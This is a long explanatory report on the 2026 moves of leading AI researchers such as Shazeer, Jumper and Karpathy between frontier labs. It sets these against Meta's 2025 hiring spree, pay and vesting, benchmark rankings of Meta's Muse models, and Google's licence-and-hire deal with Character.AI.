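# The moves of leading AI researchers between labs in summer 2026

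## Who moved in summer 2026, and the question Newcomer asked

In May and June 2026, several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence changed employers within about five weeks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, joined its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, for Anthropic. Bloomberg soon reported that two Gemini researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, would also join Anthropic. Barret Zoph, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who had returned to the company in January, left again.

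In June, Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and their investors, compared these moves with Meta's 2025 hiring spree and asked what the new moves show about the race to build the strongest foundation models.

### What these researchers build

A foundation model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The same model can draft a contract, write software or answer a customer's question, so improving the model improves everything that runs on it. A frontier lab is a company that trains foundation models at or near the current best level.

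Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, predicting what comes next at each point. When a prediction is wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve similar predictions. Over trillions of words, the model gains broad knowledge and skill. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and behave as its makers want. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), the pretraining team runs the huge training jobs that give Claude its core knowledge and capabilities. Pretraining is also the expensive stage, as the Miami Herald noted in its report on Karpathy, and small decisions made during it affect every product built on the model. A lab cannot afford to repeat full-size runs many times to compare choices,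 so somebody has to judge from smaller trials what will still work at full size, and few people have done that often.

The architecture is the design of the model's internal computation. Nearly all current foundation models use some version of the transformer, which Shazeer and seven co-authors introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017. In each layer, a transformer computes how relevant the pieces of its input are to one another and combines their information accordingly. Shazeer was also an early proponent of the "mixture of experts", a design in which only a few parts of the network run for any given piece of text, so the model can grow much larger without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer.

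His new job at OpenAI is to lead research on architecture. *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, explains why a lab might want someone in that role now. It says that the gains from enlarging pretraining are shrinking, and that the transformer's structure makes it poor at tracking a state that keeps changing. Given a long text, the transformer works more by looking back through what came earlier than by keeping an up-to-date memory. Huxiu calls this an industry consensus, which is a broad claim to base on the work it cites, all of it connected with Google DeepMind. Still, the article shows what OpenAI might hope to gain from one hire, since a better architecture would make every later model stronger or cheaper.

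AI companies give senior researchers much of their pay in shares, or in rights to shares, which vest, or come to belong to the employee, on a set schedule. If a grant vests in equal parts over four years, someone who leaves after two years keeps half of it and usually forfeits the rest. How much a researcher gives up by leaving therefore depends on the date. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thinks Shazeer and Jumper were probably among the researchers to whom Google had given special stock options that vest faster than usual. He writes in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (2026) that Google adopted the practice to stop rivals such as Meta from luring its best people away.

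### Where the labs stood in June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares on a stock exchange. West Virginia University's newsletter *From the AI Frontier* (2026) put the planned offerings at $60 billion each. OpenAI was still spending far more than it earned. *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that the company had burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter and that ChatGPT's market share had fallen below half as Gemini and Claude gained users. Kahn considered Anthropic's models the world's leading ones for long autonomous tasks, especially in coding and cybersecurity. But in mid-June the US government put export controls on the company's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had to switch them off for all users. They were still off when Jumper announced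 he was joining Anthropic.

Google DeepMind had money and users but lacked momentum. Kahn noted that its best available models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese labs, and that the next large Gemini release was arriving about four months after the last. Meta was further behind. One of its executives told the newsletter Big Technology that the company was already behind on reasoning and mixture of experts when it built Llama 4, its 2025 model. Meta had since released Muse Spark, and Peers, in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*, treated the new model as a reminder that the company was still competing. Reorganisation had also hurt morale at Meta. Transformer reported an internal memo in which the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the company's handling of the reorganisation "atrocious".

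Besides these large companies, the field included startup labs founded to train their own foundation models. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati set up with Zoph and others, was the most prominent of them to lose founders. Fortune (2026) took a run of departures there in January as a sign that such startups may find it hard to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese startups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had built competitive models, but they were not hiring from the same pool of people.

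### The moves, one by one

| Date (2026) | Who | Old post | New post | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Andrej Karpathy | Founder of Eureka Labs, an education startup | Pretraining team, Anthropic | Own startup to frontier lab |
| June 17 or 18 | Noam Shazeer | Vice president of engineering and co-lead of Gemini, Google | Head of architecture research, OpenAI | Frontier lab to rival |
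| June 19 | John Jumper | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Frontier lab to rival |
| Reported by June 20 | Barret Zoph | Head of enterprise sales, OpenAI | None announced at the time | Exit from a commercial post |
| Reported June 23 | Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | Gemini researchers, Google | Anthropic | Frontier lab to rival |
| Reported in June | Ashish Vaswani and colleagues | Essential AI, a startup | Nvidia | Large company takes on a startup's team |

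Kahn dates Shazeer's announcement to Thursday, June 18. But Huxiu published its article about the move at 7:11 that evening in Beijing, which was 4:11 in the morning in California, so he probably announced it there on the evening of Wednesday, June 17. News of Zoph's exit came from the press. Kahn credits The Verge, and Transformer already listed the exit in the same weekly issue as Shazeer's move. The source for Adler and Pritzel is Bloomberg's report of Tuesday, June 23, as relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng in *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026).

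Press coverage at the time tended to group the moves together. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, covered only the two researchers who left Google in the same week. A Business Insider article, reposted by the blog newscontroller (2026), added Karpathy and described all three as hires that could "tip the scales" of a close race. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, from the news site Axios, was more careful and counted only Shazeer and Jumper as "genuine lab-to-lab defections". Nvidia's hiring of the Essential AI team, which included the transformer co-author Ashish Vaswani, is part of the consolidation that people expect among startups, and Zoph's departure remained unexplained.

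The distinction matters for working out who gained. When Shazeer goes to OpenAI, Google loses one of the people running its main model and a direct competitor gains him, so both the loss and the gain affect the gap between the two companies. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for the deal that brought him back from his own startup. The moves of Jumper, Adler and Pritzel follow the same pattern.

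Karpathy's move to Anthropic in May 2026 did not take a researcher from another frontier lab, although the headlines made it look as if it did. "OpenAI co-founder joins Anthropic" was accurate, but he had left OpenAI for the second time in 2024 and had been running Eureka Labs since. Intelligibberish's *Karpathy Joins Anthropic* placed him in an "exodus" from OpenAI, while also noting that Eureka Labs had not formally shut down. That is fair as a history of OpenAI's founders but wrong as an account of May 2026, since he no longer worked there.

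Zoph's departure is harder to classify. He was known for his research and led post-training at OpenAI before leaving in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. He and the startup dispute why he left it. He returned to OpenAI in January 2026 as head of enterprise sales, and he held that job when he left in June. Kahn could not immediately reach him to ask why he had left OpenAI. The reports from that week contain no evidence that he was still shaping OpenAI's models, which would be needed to count his departure as a research loss.

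David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, had also left to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. His departure deprived Google of a senior scientist without strengthening an existing rival, at least at first. Researchers also kept returning from startup labs to the large ones after June. In early August, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described the departure of Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She had said the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a narrower job, and days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI.

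Sorting the moves by origin and destination doesn't explain why the researchers moved. As of June 23, neither Shazeer nor Jumper had said publicly why he was leaving.

### Newcomer's question

Newcomer had covered the market for AI researchers for at least a year before it compared the two summers. *AI Talent Wars Bring Unprecedented Pay Packages as Meta Throws Down* (Dotan, 2025) opens with a senior Meta leader telling an executive at another technology company that he is on a list of leading people in AI, then pitching Meta's plans. The executive declines. Dotan called Pascal's wager "the play of the moment", after the 17th-century argument that belief in God is worth any finite sacrifice if the possible reward is infinite. By the same logic, a company that thinks the winner of the AI race will take an almost unlimited prize can justify almost any salary for a person who might improve its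 odds, even slightly.

In January 2026 the newsletter returned to the subject when Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, left Thinking Machines for OpenAI. In *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, Renbarger and Weber (2026) gave two possible explanations for the pay on offer. A company's worth may now depend far more than before on the skills of a few people, who can therefore demand a much larger share of the company and leave investors and other founders with a smaller one. Or the pay may be a by-product of a bubble in valuations and would shrink with it. They did not claim to know which explanation was right, but they thought the departures could point to a bubble, because people who leave a young startup, even a richly funded one, for a comparatively mature company may simply be choosing the more certain reward.

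June's moves complicate that argument, because caution can hardly explain them even if it explains January's. Shazeer and Jumper left a profitable public company worth more than $4 trillion, whose employees can sell their shares as soon as they vest, for two companies that were losing money and had not yet gone public. A bubble could still help explain the moves in a different way. According to a Business Insider analysis summarised by ifeng, talent in Silicon Valley goes where shares have the most room to rise, and a company about to go public offers more of that than Google can. On this view, high valuations attracted the researchers, whether or not those valuations are sound. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper repeatedly, doubts that money decided Jumper's move and thinks he must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. This is one journalist's reading of Jumper's character,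 but if correct, it is worse news for Google than being outbid, because Google can raise pay more easily than it can change what it is like to work there.

Meta was behind in 2025, when it recruited more than a dozen researchers from DeepMind, Scale AI and elsewhere to catch up. The companies hiring in June 2026 were already ahead, at least of the lab their recruits were leaving. The moves could therefore be a cause of a lab's lead, if a trailing lab can get ahead by hiring, or a result of it, if the best researchers mostly join whichever lab is winning.

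Coverage that week often mixed the two ideas. Business Insider treats the hires as a cause when it talks of tipping the scales, while Kahn reads the departures mainly as a sign of what insiders think of Google DeepMind's prospects. Axios describes how both could be true. The most coveted researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments, but they also attract other scientists, so one or two important hires or departures can lead to more. A lab slightly ahead would then pull further ahead through recruiting. The pressure to choose early also rises if, as many in the industry believe, only a short time remains before recursive self-improvement, when AI systems help build their successors, which then help build theirs.

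Adler and Pritzel are the obvious test of this. Both co-wrote the 2021 *Nature* paper on AlphaFold with Jumper, who won a share of the Nobel Prize for that system for predicting protein structures. News of their move to Anthropic came four days after his. They may have followed him, or they may equally have decided before he said anything in public, for the same reasons he did.

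## Meta's 2025 hiring spree

Meta sought researchers in summer 2025 because its own models had disappointed. It had released the first Llama 4 models that April, and developers were unenthusiastic. The company had also entered a version tuned for conversation in a popular public leaderboard and then released a different one, which led outsiders to doubt its advertised scores. If the trouble lay in research decisions, as the executive's account to Big Technology suggests, buying more chips would not have fixed it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out to hire people who had made such decisions well at other labs.

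### The Scale AI deal and the new lab

Meta's hiring spree began with Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data for AI developers. In June 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale, and Wang moved to Meta and became chief AI officer. *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Nusca and Sternlicht, 2025) gives the stake as 49%, and *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025), an article for The Verge, gives the price as $14.3 billion. These figures value Scale at about $29 billion. Field, like much of the press, calls the deal an acquisition, but other owners kept 51% and Scale carried on as a separate company.

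Meta's $14.3 billion paid for shares as well as for hiring Wang. It was still an expensive way to begin the hiring spree, since the same money would have paid for about 70 contracts of $200 million, the amount Bloomberg reported for one recruit from Apple. Wang had built a data business but had never led the training of a frontier model. Part of his job, according to Fortune (2025), was to help recruit a small, high-priced group of researchers who had.

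Meta put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence is the industry's word for machines that would outperform people at every task. Most of the star recruits joined a small unit within the division called TBD Lab. Wang also took charge of thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers outside that unit.

Meta then approached individuals directly. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, joined in June, as did Daniel Gross, who had been running Safe Superintelligence, the startup lab of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. On June 27 Meta signed four researchers from OpenAI. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025) named them as Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's Perception team. Other recruits came from Google and Apple.

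Wang published a list of 11 recruits, seven of whom had worked at OpenAI. *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that seven of the 11 had first degrees from Chinese universities, four of them from Tsinghua in Beijing. Many had gone on to doctorates at leading American universities and then to jobs or internships at the big labs. Those labs are among the few places where anyone can practise on the largest computing systems, so Meta could not train its own staff to do the work, or at least not quickly.

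Amy Anton, who recruits AI specialists for the investment firm Lightspeed Venture Partners, told the Post famous hires draw others. Zuckerberg added another attraction by saying Meta would offer the most computing power per researcher. But Anton warned against keeping "a trophy case of researchers" and thought the publicity might make Meta's existing staff feel undervalued and drive some of them out.

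### Offers, contracts and rumours

Published figures for Meta's pay range from $8 million to $1.5 billion. Some are offers, which the recipient may have turned down, and a few are signed contracts. Others are second-hand claims, which the press has often repeated as if they were salaries.

Two people told Newcomer's Dotan in June 2025 that Meta was offering people with experience building generative models between $8 million over four years ($2 million a year) and $20 million a year, mostly in stock. This is the best evidence on Meta's offers because it covers a group of candidates, whereas each of the more famous numbers concerns a single person or comes from a competitor.

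The $100 million figure came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of that size and called the campaign "crazy". He was not a neutral source, since Meta was recruiting from his company, and Dotan noted that many people in the industry were sceptical of the claim. The amount is more plausible than it sounds, because an offer at the top of Newcomer's range would pay $80 million over four years. Altman's description of it as a bonus is more doubtful, because a sum paid on arrival is worth much more to the recipient than the same sum in shares spread over four years. Altman also said that Meta's offers were failing, but within two weeks four of his researchers had signed.

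The most often cited figure for a signed contract is $200 million, which Bloomberg reported as the value of a multiyear contract for the engineer who previously led Apple's AI models team. This is firmer than Altman's claim because it concerns an identifiable person who took the job, but it rests on a news report, and Meta has not published the terms. Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate". He did not correct any of them, and he agreed that Meta was paying a premium for the best people. He had reason to play the figures down because thousands of existing employees were reading them.

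In 2025 Meta made its largest reported offer to Andrew Tulloch, who had worked there for 11 years before he left for OpenAI and then helped found Thinking Machines Lab. *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), cites a Wall Street Journal report that the package could have been worth up to $1.5 billion if Tulloch had earned the highest bonuses and Meta's shares had done exceptionally well. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called that description inaccurate when the Journal first published it. Tulloch declined the offer, then joined Meta some months later on terms that neither side has disclosed.

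Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto's business school, told the Post that Meta made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024. If the right person raised that by 10%, the gain would be more than $6 billion a year, and $100 million would be cheap. A hire would need to add only 0.16% to one year's profit to cover a single $100 million payment. But Goldfarb also said that nobody yet knows how much AI will change the business, so it isn't obvious whether these people are overpaid or underpaid. The calculation also depends on one person causing the gain, when hundreds of people work on a model and Meta had to pay many of them.

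### What a $200 million package pays

The $200 million contract would pay $50 million a year if it runs for four years, or $40 million a year if it runs for five. The four-year figure is about three times the $17.1 million that the median S&P 500 chief executive earned in 2024, but less than the $63 million earned by Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive.

The amount the engineer would lose by leaving after 12 months depends on the vesting schedule. The table gives three examples, each assuming that the package is entirely shares and that the share price stays level.

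| Vesting over four years | Kept after 12 months | Lost by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts, 25% a year | $50 million | $150 million |
| Weighted towards the end: 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | $20 million | $180 million |
| Weighted towards the start: 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | $80 million | $120 million |

The exact departure date can also matter. Under the equal schedule, someone who left after 11 months would keep $37.5 million if the shares vested every quarter, but nothing if no shares vested until the first anniversary.

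A rival that wants to hire this engineer after a year has to make up for the unvested $150 million or offer something he values more. That becomes harder if Meta's share price rises. A 50% increase would make the unvested part worth $225 million. The schedule also protects Meta, because it pays only for the time it gets. A recruit who leaves after a year has cost it $50 million, so adding up the headline totals overstates what Meta has spent on the people who left early.

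### Who stayed and who left

At least eight people left Meta Superintelligence Labs within two months of Zuckerberg announcing it, according to TipRanks's summary of a Business Insider report. Most were long-serving staff who had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure, but some were new recruits. A Meta spokesperson said that some attrition was normal for an organisation of that size and that most of those who left had been there for years.

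That answer is fair for the new recruits. Field reported in The Verge at the end of August 2025 that only Ethan Knight had left TBD Lab. Two others, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had reportedly never started their jobs there. Rohan Varma and Chaya Nayak left other parts of the division. But the spokesperson's answer also fits Anton's warning that a public contest for stars would put off existing staff. Losing veterans also does harm, because newcomers depend on systems that others built and understand.

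Wang reorganised the division in August, and Fortune reported that he had closed at least one team and that some executives would probably leave. Meta also paused hiring across the division while it planned its 2026 headcount, except for posts it considered critical. Another reorganisation in 2026 hurt morale.

Meta kept recruiting after the pause. Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) reported in January that two more Apple researchers had gone to Meta. Haoxuan You joined the superintelligence division, and Bailin Wang went to work on recommendations, the systems that choose what users see. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta from OpenAI in August 2026.

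People were also leaving Meta. Axios wrote that month that several of the company's prized recruits had quickly moved on, some to OpenAI. Tulloch told colleagues on September 9 that he was leaving too, but didn't say where he was going. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source briefed on the matter who said he had put off his departure until Meta launched its new AI assistant, Muse, which it did on September 8. He had been back for about a year at most. His exit counts against the idea that enough money will keep a researcher, but he seems to have finished the work Meta most needed from him that summer.

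### The models that followed

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, ten months after the Scale deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes a reasoning model that works with text and images, uses software tools and can coordinate several AI agents on one task. Muse Spark 1.1 followed on July 9, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes improvements in coding and in operating a computer. By September 2, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3, its fourth Spark release in five months.

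Muse Spark 1.3 was the first sign in independent testing that Meta might have caught up. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) quoted the testing firm Artificial Analysis' finding that only two Claude models scored higher on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. The version that earned this score was in limited preview for Meta's partners, and most developers could not use it. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Muse Spark 1.3 roughly matched OpenAI's newest flagship on a separate index for coding agents and scored about three points below the leader, Claude Fable 5.1.

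On October 12 Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Meta had let anyone download Llama, but it kept both new models proprietary and offered Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding product.

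Two weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced most of the tests in its index, and Meta's position changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that 60% of the new index rests on questions or answers that the firm and its partners keep private, so developers cannot train on them, even by accident. The index also gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Wonder Full can have scored no higher than that overall. Wonder Full led one of the nine tests, on work with documents, which counts for 5% of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) later gave the standard Muse Wonder's score as 44.

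| Results from (2026) | Meta's model | Its score | GPT-6 Astra | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | 61 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 53 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Late October and early November | Muse Wonder | 44 | 57 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The scores in different rows are not comparable. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61, then 53, then 57, so the scale must have shifted between the dates. The gap between Astra and Meta's model within each row can still be compared. Meta's model was one point ahead in September and three ahead in October, then 13 behind. Part of that fall comes from comparing the standard Wonder with the Full version, but even Wonder Full was at least seven points behind Astra on the new tests.

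One explanation is that Meta had tuned its models to well-known public benchmarks, a practice the industry calls "benchmaxxing". That suspicion is natural after Llama 4, so *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports tests on tasks that Meta had not targeted during post-training. Meta found that Wonder Full did better on these tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, and attributes this to the larger pretrained model. This is useful evidence that Meta's models are becoming more broadly capable, but it doesn't show how Wonder Full compares with Claude or GPT on unfamiliar work, because the comparison is only with Meta's own earlier model.

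The other explanation is that the new index tests more of what Meta's models do badly. Knowledge is the main weakness of Muse Ember, the small model that Meta released on November 9. It answered only 21.1% of the questions correctly on the firm's knowledge test, against 34.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5, partly because it left most of them unanswered. Meta was also not the only company to drop back. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model whose maker has promised to publish its weights, trailed the leader by 12 points on the new index, while the best such model had trailed by only three on the old one. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be.

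In the ranking, Meta has done best on cost. Ember scored 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, but cost $0.14 per task compared with Haiku's $0.41. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Ember as a model for the routine work that AI agents repeat all day, such as calling tools and extracting information from long documents. But Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher for $1.27.

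By November 17 the leading models had changed again. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. It mentioned Meta only in the cost comparison, where Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with a model that no other model beat on both score and price.

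### Failure, or recovery after a lag

By Meta's account, it began rebuilding its whole AI system from first principles in about August 2025. The first model arrived eight months later and a competitive one after 13 months. That is not slow for a lab that was starting again, because training a foundation model takes many months even when the data, software and computers are ready. It was therefore too early to call the hiring spree a failure in the autumn of 2025, when Meta had spent billions and had no new model, veterans were leaving, and some recruits had left or never arrived. The departures were a poor guide to the result, since Meta lost recruits throughout and its models still improved.

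The claim that Meta bought its way back is better supported, but only in part. In September and early October 2026, one of its models matched or beat OpenAI's best on the leading independent index, which Llama 4 never did. On the harder and more private tests since then, Meta has been behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is a serious competitor again, particularly in cheap models, but it does not have one of the strongest models.

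It is harder to say how much of the recovery the new researchers caused, because Meta changed nearly everything at once. It trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, so some of the improvement must come from computing power that the company would have bought anyway. But Meta already had plenty of chips when it built Llama 4, and they were not enough. The new researchers probably let Meta make better use of its computers, though outsiders cannot measure how much they contributed.

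Meta's investors may not care much whether its models are the best. Analysts told Fortune in August 2025 that shareholders mainly wanted better products that would hold people's attention and sell more advertising, and saw superintelligence as a means to that end. The assistant that Meta launched in September 2026 can send emails and shop online for its users. If billions of people use it, a cheap model that handles those tasks reliably could earn back what Meta spent on hiring, even if Claude and GPT remain better.

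## How Google paid to bring Shazeer back and lost him again

In August 2024, ten months before Meta's hiring spree, Google made a reported $2.7 billion deal that brought Noam Shazeer back from the startup he had co-founded. That is almost twice Meta's largest reported offer to one researcher, although Google's money also paid for technology and about 30 of Shazeer's colleagues. He stayed for less than two years before leaving for OpenAI.

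### The chatbot Google would not release

Shazeer studied mathematics and computer science at Duke University and joined Google in 2000. His early work there improved Google Search's spelling correction, according to ITWeb. He left in 2009 and returned in 2012 to work at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, according to Huxiu. iFeng's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) cites a podcast interview in which he said he seems to join Google every 12 years, in 2000, 2012 and 2024.

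By 2021 Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release a chatbot called Meena to the public. Google refused, citing safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tangermann in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Get a Single AI Researcher Back*. Google had more to lose than a startup, because people relied on its search results and a chatbot that invented facts could damage that trust. But Shazeer expected chatbots to eventually replace search and create trillions of dollars in value. Kahn writes that Shazeer was frustrated by how slowly Google brought LaMDA, Meena's successor, to market. He adds that people in the industry think Shazeer wrote a leaked anonymous memo describing Google as too bureaucratic and too afraid of risk to succeed in AI.

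Contrary Research reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked the two men to stay, but they left in late 2021. Shazeer described leaving as "the next step to get [the] technology out there to billions of users". OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year later, and Google spent the following years trying to catch up on a kind of product it had already built.

Shazeer and De Freitas founded Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters or imitations of famous people. The startup raised $193 million from investors and trained its own foundation models because it could not yet get good enough ones elsewhere. By 2024 it had about 20 million monthly users, most of them between 13 and 25, but it was struggling. Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel and later its interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that it had become "insanely expensive to train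 frontier models", according to Capital Brief. Character.AI had been discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars from Google since at least November 2023, but the two companies eventually made a different kind of deal.

### What Google bought from Character.AI

Character.AI announced the deal on August 2, 2024. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024, Reuters) reports that Google received a non-exclusive licence to the startup's language model technology. Character.AI could therefore keep using the technology and license it to other companies. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* describes the licence as covering the startup's current technology, so Google apparently got no rights to anything Character.AI might develop later.

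Google paid about $2.7 billion, according to *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius* (Kruppa and Thomas, 2024), the Wall Street Journal report on which most later accounts rely. The money went to Character.AI, not directly to Shazeer, and most of it probably ended up with shareholders. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the amount investors were to receive as $88 a share. That was about two and a half times the share price in the last funding round, which had valued Character.AI at $1 billion. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024) gives a matching price, which valued the whole company at $2.5 billion.

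If Character.AI bought out every share at that price, it spent $2.5 billion and kept about $200 million. Neither company has confirmed this split, but it would fit Perella's statement that the deal left the startup enough money to operate for 18 months.

Shazeer was one of those shareholders, and Kruppa and Thomas's sources put his proceeds at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Wikipedia article *Noam Shazeer* estimates $750 million to $1 billion by multiplying $2.5 billion by a stake of 30% to 40%. The stake is a guess, so the estimate's accuracy depends on it. The money was for shares he already held, and he would have earned something similar by selling the company.

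Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees, all from the research team, joined Google DeepMind. Google made Shazeer a technical co-lead of Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals, a senior DeepMind researcher.

Character.AI kept its chatbots, its users and about 100 employees, with Perella in charge. In its announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, the company promised "greater use of third-party LLMs [large language models] alongside our own". DeepLearning.AI's article stated that the startup would stop developing its own models and use openly available ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Character.AI had not announced that, but Perella soon confirmed that it had stopped competing to train frontier models. The company also remained responsible for its chatbots, and early in 2026 it agreed to settle several lawsuits in which families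 linked them to suicides and mental health crises among teenagers, according to 龙's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*.

### Why companies license and hire

By August 2024, large technology companies had begun to avoid buying startups, even though buying one is the simplest way to get a startup's researchers and technology.

| Licence-and-hire deal | Reported payment | Who moved |
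|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | The co-founders and dozens of staff |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not given by Reuters | Several co-founders and other employees |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two co-founders and about 30 researchers |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of staff |

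The companies have said little about why they chose this form, but a likely reason was to avoid an antitrust review. In the United States, a company that plans a large acquisition must notify the antitrust authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days, while they decide whether to investigate. An investigation can add many months. A non-exclusive licence does not normally count as an acquisition, because the owner keeps the technology, and hiring someone doesn't count either. Google had particular reason to avoid a review in 2024, when it was defending two federal monopoly cases.

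Google could also choose what to take. It wanted researchers for Gemini and had no obvious use for a chatbot company popular with teenagers. A buyer normally takes on a company's staff, contracts and legal liabilities, while a licensee leaves most of them with the startup. People can still sue the licensee if they think it shares the blame for a harm.

Speed also matters, because researchers may take other jobs while lawyers work on a merger. After OpenAI's agreement to buy Windsurf, an AI coding startup, collapsed, Google hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and others in a deal worth about $2.4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Google said it was not taking a stake in Windsurf, whereas Meta's arrangement with Alexandr Wang was partly an ordinary investment because Meta took a stake in Scale AI.

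A company that pays for this kind of deal cannot stop the startup from licensing the same models to a rival, and Perella said that Character.AI would look for further licensing deals. The paying company may also face scrutiny from regulators, who were already examining the Microsoft and Amazon deals when Google signed its own, Cai reported.

Prices in these deals have little to do with how much money a startup has raised. Microsoft paid half of Inflection's $1.3 billion total, while Google paid 14 times Character.AI's. That difference is easier to explain by how much each buyer wanted particular people than by the value of the models. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "particularly thrilled to welcome back Noam", and Kruppa and Thomas found that people inside Google widely saw his return as the main reason for the payment.

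### What the payment could not secure

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026), the arrangement required Shazeer to return to Google. He met that condition when he started work. The licence was complete once Character.AI handed over the technology, and Google presumably still holds it, though models from mid-2024 are of little use to a frontier lab two years later. But Shazeer was free to resign, and American courts don't order people to keep working for an employer they want to leave.

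Google could only make it expensive for Shazeer to leave. Companies often do this by holding back part of a founder's money and paying it over several years. They can do so whether they buy the startup or license its technology, so acquiring Character.AI outright would not have made it any harder for Shazeer to leave.

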